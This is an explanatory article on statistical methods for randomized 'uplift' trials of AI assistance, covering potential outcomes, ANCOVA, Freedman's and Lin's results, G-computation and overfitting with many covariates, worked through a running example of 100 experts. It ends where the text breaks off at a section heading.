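# Covariate adjustment with cross-fitting in randomized trials of AI assistance

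## What does an uplift trial estimate, and what are baseline covariates for?

An uplift trial is a randomized trial that measures the effect of access to an AI system on human performance at a task. Researchers recruit people who can attempt the task, randomly assign some of them an AI assistant, and have the rest work without it. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of that effect. AI developers and governments use such estimates to judge, for example, how much a model could help someone with dangerous biology, or how much it speeds up programmers.

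Before the task begins, researchers usually record baseline covariates, which are facts about each participant such as years of experience or a score on a practice test. Covariate adjustment uses these facts to estimate the effect more precisely than a simple comparison of the two groups' averages would. The oldest method is linear regression. Newer methods combine machine-learning models with cross-fitting, which predicts each participant's result using a model trained only on data from other participants.

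### Potential outcomes and random assignment

Take one expert in such a trial. She would get some score with the AI and some score without it. If those scores are 62 and 55, the AI is worth 7 points to her. Statisticians call the two scores her potential outcomes and write them $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$ for participant $i$. Nobody ever sees both, because an expert who has done the task with AI cannot go back and do it fresh without. Researchers therefore aim at the average treatment effect, the mean of the individual differences over all $n$ participants:

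$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\{Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\}.$$

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) spells out two assumptions implicit in this notation. One participant's score must not depend on another participant's group, or "arm" (no interference), and there must be only one version of the treatment. An expert who passes AI output to a colleague in the control arm violates the no-interference assumption. A provider who updates the model halfway through the trial creates a second version of the treatment.

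How people are assigned to the two arms can change even the sign of the estimated effect. The textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with an effect close to −0.5. If a doctor could foresee every patient's response and treated only those who would benefit, the treated patients would be 2.17 units better off than the untreated ones. Assigning treatment by coin flip would instead give a difference of −0.55. Letting experts decide for themselves whether to use AI creates much the same problem as the first doctor's choices, because the people who expect to gain from it will use it.

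Random assignment removes this problem. If a lottery puts exactly half of the participants in the AI arm, each person has a one-in-two chance of being in it. Averaged over every assignment the lottery could produce, the mean score in the AI arm equals the mean that all $n$ people would have had with AI, and the mean score in the control arm equals the mean they would all have had without it. The difference in means (AI arm minus control arm) is therefore "unbiased", meaning that it equals $\tau$ on average. Jerzy Neyman proved this in 1923 without assuming any model of what makes a score high or low.

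### A running example: 100 experts

Suppose that 100 experts take part, 50 in each arm, and that scores in each arm have a standard deviation of 20 points. The researchers have recorded 40 baseline covariates on each expert, so $n = 100$ and $p = 40$. The sample size is realistic. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 studies with the people running them, and the median number of participants was 110.

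There are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 people out of 100, and each would give a somewhat different difference in means. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across all those possible assignments. Neyman's formula for its square is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{V_{\text{AI}}}{n_{\text{AI}}}+\frac{V_{\text{control}}}{n_{\text{control}}}-\frac{V_{\text{effect}}}{n},$$

where $n_{\text{AI}}$ and $n_{\text{control}}$ are the sizes of the arms, $V_{\text{AI}}$ and $V_{\text{control}}$ are the variances of the scores with and without AI, and $V_{\text{effect}}$ is the variance of the individual effects. No data can reveal the last term, again because nobody shows both scores. Analysts drop it, which on average makes the estimated variance too large or leaves it right, never too small. In the example that gives

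$$\sqrt{\frac{400}{50}+\frac{400}{50}}=\sqrt{16}=4 \text{ points}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If the AI arm averages 61 and the control arm 55, the estimate is 6 points and the interval runs from −1.8 to 13.8. Coverage is the share of repeated trials in which the interval contains the true effect, and for a 95% interval it should be at least 95%. The textbook simulates a trial of 100 units and finds coverage of 94.7% when the effect is the same for everyone, 98.9% when a unit's two potential outcomes are unrelated, and 100% when they are negatively related. Coverage exceeds 95% in the last two cases because of the dropped term.

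A type I error is declaring an effect where there is none. An analyst who declares an effect whenever the 95% interval excludes zero will do so in about 5% of trials of an AI that has no effect. In the running example, the interval excludes zero once the difference reaches 7.8 points, so an AI that adds 8 points would be detected only about half the time. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, want a type I error rate of 0.5% for novel claims, which raises the threshold to 11.2 points.

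A trial of this size is likely to detect only large effects. Halving the standard error by recruitment alone would take 400 experts, who are scarce. Baseline covariates can reduce the standard error without more recruitment, and the researchers may already have them.

### What researchers can record beforehand

A trial can easily end up with 40 baseline covariates. The most obvious is a pre-test, a short task of the same kind that everyone does without AI. Others include years of experience and familiarity with AI tools. Participants can also forecast how long the task will take them, which may capture aspects of their skill that no questionnaire covers. Kelly and colleagues add attitudes to AI, motivation, confidence in one's own ability and technical setup. If different participants get different tasks, features of the task can also be covariates.

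A covariate is useful to the degree that it predicts the outcome. Some of the 20-point spread in the example exists before anyone opens the AI, because some experts are better at the task than others. If a pre-test measures that skill, the analyst no longer has to treat that part of the spread as noise. Adjusting for a covariate that doesn't predict the outcome brings no such gain, and it can lose power in a small sample, as Morris, Walker and colleagues (2021) note in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials*.

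### Chance imbalance is not confounding

A properly randomized trial makes a fair comparison without covariates, so it is a mistake to think that their purpose is to repair an unfair one. This second account of what covariates are for is very common. Paskov and colleagues, for example, write that AI literacy "may act as a confounder" if it is unevenly distributed or uncontrolled within a study.

Confounding causes systematic error. In a set of data on kidney stones that the textbook reproduces, 77% of patients with large stones had open surgery, against 24% of those with small stones. Large stones are harder to treat, so open surgery had a lower overall success rate than a less invasive procedure (78% against 83%), even though it did better among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large ones (73% against 69%). The same study with ten times as many patients would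 give the same misleading result, because patients with large stones would still be more likely to have open surgery.

A lottery assigns experts to arms without bias, but it can still spread them unevenly. Suppose 30 of the 100 experts use AI heavily at work. An even split would put 15 in each arm, but more than a quarter of all possible assignments are at least as lopsided as 18 to 12. If heavy users score 10 points higher than the others whichever arm they are in, an 18–12 split in favour of the AI arm raises the estimate by 1.2 points. The opposite split is equally likely and lowers it by the same amount.

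The standard error of 4 points already includes this, because it is calculated from the 20-point spread within each arm, and heavy users' higher scores are part of that spread. Senn (2012), in *Seven myths of randomisation in clinical trials*, gives an example from a trial of a bedwetting drug, in which 29 patients each took the drug for one fortnight and a placebo for another. They had an average of 2.17 more dry nights on the drug. Comparing each patient's two results removes the differences between patients and gives a confidence interval from 0.91 to 3.43. Analysing the same numbers as if they came from two separate groups gives an interval from 0.24 to 4.10. The second interval is wider because the ordinary calculation for two groups allows for chance differences between them.

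Testing the arms for baseline differences therefore makes little sense. *The Epistemology behind Covariate Adjustment* (2024) argues that randomization produced any difference between them, so a "significant" imbalance is a false positive by definition. With 40 covariates and the usual 5% threshold, an analyst should expect about two false positives. The same paper rejects after-the-fact adjustment as a remedy for imbalance and recommends repeating the trial.

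I think the best version of the practitioners' worry still holds. Unbiasedness describes the average estimate over all possible assignments, but a research team has only one assignment. *Randomization Tests that Condition on Non-Categorical Covariate Balance* (2018) warns that unadjusted estimates "could be confounded by the realized covariate imbalance at hand".

 

Senn makes a similar point with two dice. Before either is rolled, the chance of a total of 10 is 1/12. After the red die is rolled, the chance is zero if it shows 3 or less and 1/6 otherwise, so someone who has seen it should no longer use 1/12. Similarly, an analyst who knows that heavy AI users split 18 to 12 should take that imbalance into account rather than rely on the probabilities that applied before randomization.

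*A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) defines two terms that reconcile these positions. Ex-ante bias is the average error over all possible assignments, and it is zero under randomization. Ex-post bias is the expected error given the assignment that actually occurred, such as the 1.2 points above. Squared and averaged over assignments, ex-post bias is one component of the variance. Removing the error due to uneven AI literacy therefore makes the estimate more precise, and there is no systematic bias left to correct.

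A reader who believes that chance imbalances confound a randomized trial will reject a sound trial for reporting an unadjusted estimate. The FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) accepts an unadjusted primary analysis and presents adjustment as a way to get narrower confidence intervals. An analyst with the same belief will look for imbalances and adjust for any they find. Senn, in *Testing for baseline balance in clinical trials*, instead recommends naming the predictive covariates in the trial plan and adjusting for them whether or not randomization balances them.

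### Why the measurement must come before assignment

All of this holds only for facts that the treatment cannot change, which is how the textbook defines a covariate. Adjusting for anything else can bias the estimate from an otherwise sound trial.

Suppose the researchers record which experts have a working draft after one hour, and an analyst later controls for this "early progress". Each arm contains 10 strong experts, 30 middling ones and 10 weak ones, and the AI adds 6 points to every expert's score. It also enables the middling experts to produce a working draft within the hour, which they would not have done without it.

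| Experts | Number in each arm | Score without AI | Score with AI | Draft at one hour without AI | Draft at one hour with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 90 | 96 | yes | yes |
| Middling | 30 | 60 | 66 | no | yes |
| Weak | 10 | 30 | 36 | no | no |

The plain difference in means is 66 − 60 = 6 points, which is correct. Among experts who had a draft, the AI arm has the strong and the middling, who average 73.5, while the control arm has only the strong, who average 90. Among experts without a draft, the AI arm has only the weak, who average 36, while the control arm has the middling and the weak, who average 52.5. Both comparisons give an estimated AI effect of −16.5 points, as does a regression that includes the draft as a covariate. Adjusting for the draft therefore makes the AI appear seriously harmful, even though it helped every expert.

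The adjustment went wrong because it compared different kinds of people, which created confounding in a trial that had none. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. They also found that 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 conditioned on post-treatment variables. Dropping participants because of something that happened after assignment causes the same problem as controlling for it in a regression. Even when adjusting for a step on the path from treatment to outcome creates no such mismatch, it leaves only the part of the effect that bypasses that step, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out.

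Software in uplift trials logs prompts sent, minutes worked and drafts saved, which makes it tempting to adjust for variables that treatment can affect. Kelly and colleagues suggest reporting results with and without controls for time. AI access can change time on task, so the version with time controls does not estimate the average treatment effect. A questionnaire on AI skill is also suspect if participants fill it in after learning their arm, since an expert who has just received an AI assistant may rate her skill differently.

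Questions asked before treatment can change how people respond to it. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this risk in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. For instance, ten questions about trust in AI might make an expert warier of its answers an hour later. Both arms answer the same questions, so the comparison stays fair, but it measures the effect of AI assistance on people who have just been thinking about whether to trust AI.

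### The people in the trial and everyone else

The average treatment effect defined above applies to the 100 experts who took part. Policymakers usually care about a larger group, such as all working virologists or all professional programmers. If the 100 were a random sample from that group, the same estimate would apply to both, but its standard error would differ slightly. If the individual effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, the term that analysts drop from Neyman's formula is 100/100 = 1, and the true standard error for the 100 experts is √15, or about 3.9 points. For the larger group, that term isn't subtracted because random sampling adds uncertainty, so the standard error is 4 points.

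Uplift trials rarely use random samples. Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed recruited whoever was easy to reach, and some used stand-ins, such as law students in place of lawyers, who were too expensive. Standard errors don't account for differences between the participants and the population of interest. If the volunteers are enthusiasts, who gain more from AI than other people do, random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate of the effect on enthusiasts. Adjusting for 40 covariates can make that estimate more precise, but it doesn't bring the estimate any closer to the effect on everyone else.

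## Why can regression adjust a randomized trial without biasing it?

A linear regression of the outcome on the treatment and the baseline covariates is called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). It goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the early 1930s. With one covariate, the equation is

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau T_i+\beta x_i+e_i,$$

where $Y_i$ is expert $i$'s score, $T_i$ is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, $x_i$ is the covariate (a pre-test score, say) and $e_i$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. With 40 covariates, $\beta x_i$ becomes a sum of 40 such terms. Ordinary least squares chooses the $\alpha$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ that make the sum of the squared $e_i$ as small as possible. The resulting value of $\tau$, written $\hat\tau$, is the adjusted estimate of the average treatment effect.

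### What the regression subtracts

Least squares makes the unexplained parts average exactly zero within each arm. The AI arm's average score is therefore $\hat\alpha+\hat\tau+\hat\beta\bar x_{\text{AI}}$, and the control arm's is $\hat\alpha+\hat\beta\bar x_{\text{control}}$, where $\bar x$ is an arm's average on the covariate. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_{\text{AI}}-\bar Y_{\text{control}})-\hat\beta\,(\bar x_{\text{AI}}-\bar x_{\text{control}}).$$

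ANCOVA subtracts from the difference in means the part explained by chance imbalance in the covariate. If the pre-test has the same 20-point standard deviation as the final score and a correlation of 0.6 with it, the slope $\hat\beta$ is about 0.6. The AI arm scored 6 points higher than the control arm on the final test, but it had also scored 4 points higher on the pre-test, a difference that chance often produces with 50 people per arm. The regression subtracts 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points and leaves an estimate of 3.6.

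*Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (Lin, 2013) compares regression adjustment to a problem from botany. A researcher wanted the average area of the leaves on a plant. Measuring area was slow, so he measured only a sample of the leaves, but he weighed all of them. If the sampled leaves were lighter than average, he could raise his estimate accordingly. In an uplift trial, the scores in the AI arm are a random sample of the scores all 100 experts would get with AI, and the pre-test scores, which are known for everyone, correspond to the leaf weights.

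None of this requires the linear equation to be true. If the analyst had fixed the slope at 0.6 before the trial, the adjusted estimate would be a difference in means for a new outcome, $Y_i-0.6x_i$. The AI cannot change a pre-test that people took before assignment, so its effect on the new outcome is the same as its effect on the score, and random assignment makes the estimate unbiased. The same argument works for a slope of 0 or −3. A badly chosen slope makes the estimate noisier but doesn't shift its average. The correction doesn't have to be a straight line either. *Using Machine Learning for Efficient Flexible Regression Adjustment in Economic Experiments* (List, Muir and Sun, 2022) starts from the same argument with any fixed function of the covariates in place of $\beta x_i$.

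In practice, analysts estimate the slope from the trial's own data, which introduces a small bias. This bias is one reason ANCOVA became controversial.

### How much the standard error falls

For a fixed slope $b$, the variance of $Y_i-bx_i$ within an arm is

$$V_Y-2b\,C_{xY}+b^2V_x,$$

where $V_Y$ and $V_x$ are the variances of the score and the covariate and $C_{xY}$ is their covariance. The best slope is $b=C_{xY}/V_x$, which is also the one that least squares aims for. Putting it back into the formula leaves a variance of $V_Y(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in scores within an arm that the covariate explains. If both arms have the same slope and the same variance,

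$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{adjusted}}\approx(1-R^2)\left(\frac{V_Y}{n_{\text{AI}}}+\frac{V_Y}{n_{\text{control}}}\right).$$

A correlation of 0.6 gives an $R^2$ of 0.36. Adjustment reduces the squared standard error from 16 to 0.64 × 16 = 10.24, and the standard error from 4 points to 3.2. An unadjusted trial would need 100/0.64, or about 156 participants, to match this precision. The chance of detecting an 8-point effect at the 5% threshold rises from about 50% to about 70%. At the 0.5% threshold, the smallest difference that counts as an effect drops from 11.2 points to 9.

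The standard error falls slowly at first as $R^2$ rises. An $R^2$ of 0.1 lowers it only to 3.8, and halving the unadjusted standard error requires an $R^2$ of 0.75. Even an $R^2$ of 0.36 requires a good pre-test or a similar covariate. In eight social experiments that Lin cites, $R^2$ passed 0.3 only when the covariates included an earlier measurement of the outcome.

Some researchers instead analyse each person's improvement, the final score minus the pre-test, which amounts to fixing the slope at 1. In the example, this gives a standard error of 3.6, better than no adjustment but worse than ANCOVA's 3.2. If the correlation were only 0.4, analysing improvements would raise the standard error to 4.4, because subtracting the whole pre-test would add more noise than it removed. ANCOVA would still lower it to 3.7. The FDA generally accepts adjustment for the baseline value, whether the outcome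 is the final score or the change from baseline.

### Freedman's objections

The classical case for ANCOVA assumes that the linear model is right: the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's score, the slope is the same for everyone, and the errors are random with a constant spread. Random assignment doesn't guarantee any of these assumptions. In 2008 the statistician David Freedman analyzed ANCOVA in Neyman's framework, where only the assignment to arms is random, and found three problems.

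Adjustment can make the estimate less precise than the difference in means, even in a very large trial where the covariate predicts the outcome.

Another problem was the standard error that regression software prints by default. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, gives an example with three arms, where the analyst compares two arms that each hold a quarter of the participants. The true variance of the estimate is $6/n$, but the usual formula gives $8/n$. If outcomes in the third arm become less variable, the true variance stays at $6/n$ while the formula gives $5/n$. The formula pools all the arms, so the variability of outcomes in an arm outside the comparison can determine whether it overestimates or underestimates the true variance.

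The last problem was bias in small samples. The estimated slope and the imbalance it multiplies come from the same people, so the two can be correlated across possible assignments, and then the correction doesn't average out to zero. Freedman constructs a small trial with six subjects and three treatments. The true average response under one treatment is 3.33, but the regression estimates average 2.91, even though each treatment has the same effect on everybody. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

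Many social scientists took these papers as a warning against adjustment in general.

### Lin's reply

Lin kept Freedman's framework and changed the regression. His version adds an interaction between the treatment and each covariate:

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau T_i+\beta(x_i-\bar x)+\delta\,T_i(x_i-\bar x)+e_i,$$

where $\bar x$ is the covariate's average over all participants. The $\delta$ term lets the slope differ between the arms. Fitting this equation gives the same answer as running a separate regression in each arm, using one to predict the average score if all 100 experts had AI and the other to predict the average if none did, and subtracting.

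Centring the covariate at $\bar x$ makes the coefficient on $T_i$ an estimate of the average effect. Without centring, the coefficient is the effect for someone whose covariate is zero. If the average effect is 6 points, the average pre-test score is 50, and the effect grows by 0.2 points for each point on the pre-test, the uncentred coefficient would be 6 − 0.2 × 50 = −4.

Lin proved that in large samples the interacted regression is at least as precise as both the difference in means and ANCOVA, however wrong the linear model is. This answers the objection about precision, as long as there are far fewer covariates than people in the smaller arm. A trial with 40 covariates and 50 people per arm falls far short of that condition.

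Robust standard errors correct the fault in the conventional formula, which assumes that the unexplained part of the score has the same spread for everyone. The robust or "sandwich" formula uses each participant's own squared residual instead. Lin showed that in large samples the robust standard error is either correct or too large, whether or not the regression includes interactions. When the two arms are equal in size, this is also true of the conventional standard error for ANCOVA. Freedman had proved that himself, though summaries of his critique often leave it out. The FDA accepts conventional standard errors in two-arm trials with 1:1 randomization.

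Lin also checked whether the result for large trials holds in trials of ordinary size. He took the first-year grades of 157 male students from a real experiment, assumed the treatment had no effect on anyone, and re-randomized them 250,000 times into groups of 58 and 99. The adjusted 95% intervals contained the true effect between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time, depending on the version of the robust formula. This is encouraging for uplift trials of similar size, but Lin adjusted for only one covariate, the students' high-school grades.

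The small-sample bias is the objection that Lin's reply leaves standing. He argues that it is usually negligible and gives a formula for its main component. For ANCOVA with one covariate, it is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{V_x}\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\tau_i-\tau)(x_i-\bar x)^2,$$

where $\tau_i$ is the effect on person $i$. It is zero if everyone has the same effect. Otherwise it depends on whether people at both extremes of the covariate gain more, or less, than people in the middle. Suppose that experts with average pre-test scores gain 5 points less than the average effect, and that those two standard deviations away in either direction gain 15 points more. With normally distributed pre-test scores and $n=100$, the bias is about −0.1 points, against a standard error of 3.2. No one would notice it. With many covariates it can be much larger, as Matsushita and Otsu, in *Optimal Covariate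 Selection and Higher-Order Accurate Inference for Randomized Experiments*, show.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) still prefers methods that rest on randomization alone over regression adjustment, and notes that stratified randomization can often capture the same gains in advance. This is good advice for one or two strong covariates. Researchers who have a pre-test can sort experts into groups with similar scores and randomize within each group, which prevents most of the imbalance that ANCOVA would later remove. They can't do this for 40 covariates at once, because almost every expert would be alone in a group.

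Lin keeps Freedman's recommendation to present the unadjusted averages before any regression. Readers can see that an unadjusted difference did not come from trying several models and picking one.

### Why equal arms protect the simple model

Lin uses a small example to explain why ANCOVA without interactions does so well when the arms are equal in size. Suppose the true slope is 10 in the AI arm and 2 in the control arm, and the AI arm's covariate average is 1 unit below the average for all participants. The AI arm's mean outcome should then be raised by 10. With arms of equal size, the control arm's covariate average must be 1 unit above the overall average, so its mean outcome should be lowered by 2. The estimated effect should therefore rise by 12.

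ANCOVA fits a single slope, the average of the two arms' slopes weighted by arm size. Here it is 6, so ANCOVA raises the AI mean by 6 and lowers the control mean by 6. Both corrections are wrong, but they still add up to 12.

With nine people in the AI arm for every one in the control arm, the errors no longer cancel:

| Allocation (AI : control) | Slopes | Added to AI mean | Taken from control mean | Total change in the estimate |
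|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | separate (10 and 2) | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 : 1 | shared (6) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 : 1 | separate (10 and 2) | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 9 : 1 | shared (9.2) | 9.2 | 82.8 | 92 |

The small control arm is now 9 units above the overall average, so its mean needs the bigger correction. But the shared slope comes almost entirely from the AI arm, where the covariate matters much more, so ANCOVA overcorrects by 64 points.

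Lin's general result for the extra variance of ANCOVA, compared with the interacted regression, is

$$\frac{(2\pi-1)^2}{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}\,V_D,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of participants in the AI arm and $V_D$ is the variance of the part of the individual effects that a linear function of the covariates can predict. It vanishes if $\pi=1/2$, and also if the covariates don't predict who benefits.

In an uplift trial, using ANCOVA to adjust for familiarity with AI tools could easily make the estimate less precise, because familiarity may predict scores well among people who have the AI and not at all among people who don't. Suppose one standard deviation of familiarity predicts a score 12 points higher in the AI arm and no difference in the control arm, and scores in both arms have a standard deviation of 20. With 50 experts per arm, ANCOVA reduces the standard error from 4 to 3.8. With 80 experts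 in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm, the unadjusted standard error is 5, and ANCOVA raises it to 5.3. The interacted regression gives a standard error just below 5.

Lin's own simulation has a more extreme case, in which the covariate raises the outcome in one arm and lowers it in the other. With 750 of 1,000 subjects in one arm, the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.093 for the difference in means, 0.171 for ANCOVA and 0.081 for the regression with interactions. With equal arms, it was 0.053 for the difference in means and 0.047 for both regressions.

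Such losses need unusual conditions. Lin notes in *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments* that, with two arms and a large sample, ANCOVA can hurt precision only if more than 75% of participants are in one arm or the covariate varies more closely with the treatment effect than with the expected outcome, and even then it may not. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise state in *COADVISE* that either equal allocation or a constant treatment effect guarantees ANCOVA's gain in precision, and that the interacted version requires neither.

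A trial with 100 experts in two equal arms therefore gains little from interactions, which double the number of slopes to estimate. If the arms are unequal, a compromise is to keep a single slope per covariate and weight the observations so that the smaller arm counts for more. In the 80–20 trial, each expert in the AI arm would get a weight of 0.25 and each in the control arm a weight of 4. Lin calls this the "tyranny of the minority" and shows that it matches the interacted regression in large samples.

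In a trial with three or more arms, such as no AI, a standard model and a model with extra safeguards, ANCOVA's shared slope depends partly on an arm outside the comparison. Freedman shows that ANCOVA can lose precision in a three-arm trial even when the arms are the same size. Fitting a separate regression in each arm avoids this.

Interactions complicate the standard error if the researchers want to generalize beyond the participants. The ordinary robust formula treats $\bar x$ as fixed, which is right for the 100 experts in the trial but not for a larger group from which they were randomly sampled. In the AI-familiarity example with equal arms, the formula would give a standard error of 3.6, but the correct figure for the larger group is 3.8.

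### When the outcome is success or failure

Many uplift trials record whether each participant completed the task, so the outcome is 1 or 0. ANCOVA's treatment coefficient then estimates the difference in success rates, and the results above still apply. But many analysts instead use logistic regression, which models the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). Its treatment coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the odds with AI divided by the odds without.

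That coefficient answers a different question. The FDA illustrates the problem with a hypothetical drug trial, and the same numbers fit an uplift trial in which half the experts are experienced:

| Experts | Success with AI | Success without AI | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 46.7 points |
| Inexperienced | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 | 21.0 points |
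| All | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 33.8 points |

The AI multiplies the odds of success by 8 for both experienced and inexperienced experts, but by only 4.8 for the group as a whole. There is no confounding, and a larger trial would give the same figures. The discrepancy arises because a group's odds ratio is not generally the average of its subgroups' odds ratios. Differences in success rates do average, so the overall difference of 33.8 percentage points is halfway between the subgroup differences of 46.7 and 21.0.

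A logistic regression that includes experience estimates the conditional odds ratio of 8.0, which is the effect among people with the same covariates. Leaving experience out gives 4.8, the odds ratio for the whole group. Adding a covariate to a logistic regression can therefore change the quantity being estimated, whereas adding one to a linear regression makes the estimate of the same quantity more precise. Two analysts who adjust for different covariates could report different odds ratios from the same trial and both be right. For this reason, the FDA asks drug companies to specify in advance which kind of effect they want to estimate. Uplift trials normally estimate the average effect, because the question is how much access to the AI changes a group's success rate.

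G-computation, also called standardization, gets the average effect out of a logistic regression:

1. Fit the logistic regression to all participants, with an intercept, the treatment and the covariates.
2. Predict every participant's probability of success with AI, including those in the control arm, and average the predictions.
3. Predict every participant's probability of success without AI, and average those.
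4. Subtract the second average from the first.

Suppose that random assignment puts 28 of the 50 experienced experts in the AI arm and 22 in the control arm, and that each type of expert succeeds at exactly the rate in the table. The raw success rates are then 55.8% in the AI arm and 16.9% in the control arm, a difference of 38.9 points. G-computation averages over all 100 experts in both steps, so it gives rates of 52.5% and 18.7% and recovers the true difference of 33.8 points.

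It also works in large trials when the logistic model is wrong. Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, proved this, and the key is a property that logistic regression shares with least squares: within each arm, the average predicted probability equals the observed success rate. Writing $\hat p_i(1)$ for participant $i$'s predicted probability of success with AI, the average from step 2 is therefore

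$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{all}}\hat p_i(1)=\bar Y_{\text{AI}}+\left[\frac1n\sum_{\text{all}}\hat p_i(1)-\frac{1}{n_{\text{AI}}}\sum_{\text{AI arm}}\hat p_i(1)\right].$$

This estimate is the observed success rate plus a correction for chance imbalance, as in ANCOVA. The correction compares all participants with a random sample of them, so it shrinks towards zero as the trial grows, even if the predictions are poor. This does not hold for the probit model, a close relative of logistic regression. Freedman found that averaging its predictions leaves a small error even in large samples.

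Freedman also simulated trials in which the logistic model was false. With 5,000 subjects, the true effect on the log odds for the whole group was 0.939. The logistic coefficient averaged 1.134, and the G-computation estimate averaged 0.937. With 100 subjects, the true effect was 1.245, and the averages were 1.344 and 1.248. When he switched to a covariate that predicted the outcome more strongly, the logistic coefficient rose to about 3 while the true effect stayed near 1.

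G-computation does not always improve precision. In Freedman's main simulation, where three-quarters of the subjects received the treatment, its estimate was slightly more variable than the one from the raw success rates. With the stronger covariate, its estimate was less variable.

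## What goes wrong when there are many covariates and few participants?

The running example has 40 covariates for 100 experts, and real trials can have more per participant. *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) cites medical trials with 26 covariates for 55 patients, 38 for 64 and 17 for 28. With so many slopes to choose, least squares will fit chance patterns in the scores as well as real ones, which statisticians call overfitting.

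### Forty useless covariates

In the worst case, none of the 40 covariates is related to the scores. This example also assumes that the AI adds the same amount to everyone's score, the covariates are normally distributed, and the analyst runs ANCOVA with all 40.

1. Some covariates line up with the scores by luck, and the fitted slopes pick up every such coincidence. On average, the 40 covariates "explain" 40/98, or 41%, of the variance within the arms.
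2. The residuals (the unexplained parts of the scores) therefore have a typical size of about 15 points instead of 20.
3. The usual large-sample formula computes the standard error from these residuals. It gives about 3.1 points, down from 4 without adjustment.
4. The estimate has actually become noisier. ANCOVA multiplies each chance imbalance between the arms by a slope that is itself pure noise, and the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated trials rises to about 5.2 points.
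5. The nominal 95% interval contains the true effect in only about 75% of trials.

The same regression's predictions for new experts would typically be off by about 26 points, which is worse than guessing the average score for everyone.

Pankratev and Arora (2026) demonstrate this gap in *CUPED on Steroids* with simulated data from a switchback experiment, in which a company switches whole areas between treatment and control from one period to the next. Adding 100 columns of random numbers to an ordinary regression that predicts outcomes raised the in-sample $R^2$, computed on the data used for fitting, from 36.9% to 51.5%. It lowered the cross-fitted $R^2$, for which every prediction comes from a model fitted to other data, from 19.9% to 11.0%. Adjustment multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, which gives a 30% reduction with the in-sample $R^2$ but only 6% with the cross-fitted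 one.

### Leverage and own-observation bias

Leverage measures how strongly a participant's own outcome affects the regression's prediction for her. If one more point on an expert's score would raise her prediction by 0.42 points, her leverage is 0.42. Leverage depends on her covariates and her arm but not on her score, and it is highest for people with unusual covariates. The leverages of all participants add up to the number of coefficients in the regression. ANCOVA with 40 covariates has 42 coefficients, so the average leverage among 100 experts is 0.42. A separate regression in each arm has 41 coefficients for 50 people, so the average leverage is 0.82.

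Leverage links a participant's residual to the error the regression would have made without her data:

$$e_i=(1-h_i)\,d_i,$$

where $e_i$ is her residual, $h_i$ her leverage, and $d_i$ the error in predicting her score from a regression on everyone else. With a leverage of 0.42, an error of 26 points shrinks to a residual of 15. The discrepancy is an example of own-observation bias, the error that arises when an analyst uses a model to predict a participant whose outcome helped to fit it.

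Own-observation bias can shift the estimated effect, and it can also make the standard error too small. In a trial with equally sized arms, the second problem is usually more serious.

### The estimate is usually close to unbiased

Lei and Ding (2018), in *Regression Adjustment in Completely Randomized Experiments with a Diverging Number of Covariates*, worked out how biased the interacted regression is with many covariates. The main component of the bias is

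$$\frac{n_{\text{AI}}}{n_{\text{control}}}\Delta_{\text{control}}-\frac{n_{\text{control}}}{n_{\text{AI}}}\Delta_{\text{AI}},\qquad \Delta_t=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i(t)\,H_i.$$

Here $e_i(t)$ is the signed distance between expert $i$'s potential score in arm $t$ and the best linear fit to all $n$ potential scores in that arm. $H_i$ is her leverage in a regression on the covariates that includes all $n$ people. The distances average to zero, so $\Delta_t$ is zero if everyone has the same leverage. Bias arises only if people with unusual covariates tend to fall on one side of the linear fit. When no leverage is far above the average of $p/n$, each $\Delta_t$ is at most of order $p/n$ times the typical distance.

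The bias is usually much smaller than that. Suppose the distances have a standard deviation of 16 points and the leverages have a standard deviation of 0.07, which is typical for 40 normally distributed covariates and 100 people. If the two are correlated at 0.2 in the AI arm and uncorrelated in the control arm, the bias is about 0.2 × 16 × 0.07, or 0.2 points. This figure is rough because the formula assumes fewer covariates than the example has.

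Lei and Ding's simulations had 2,000 participants and up to about 300 covariates, and the bias was too small to affect coverage. Those outcomes came from linear models, which produce little bias, so they also constructed outcomes that made the bias as large as possible. That bias did reduce coverage, and unequal arms increased it. With the constructed outcomes, the bias is 7.75 times as large when a fifth of the participants receive the treatment as when half do.

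### The standard error is often much too small

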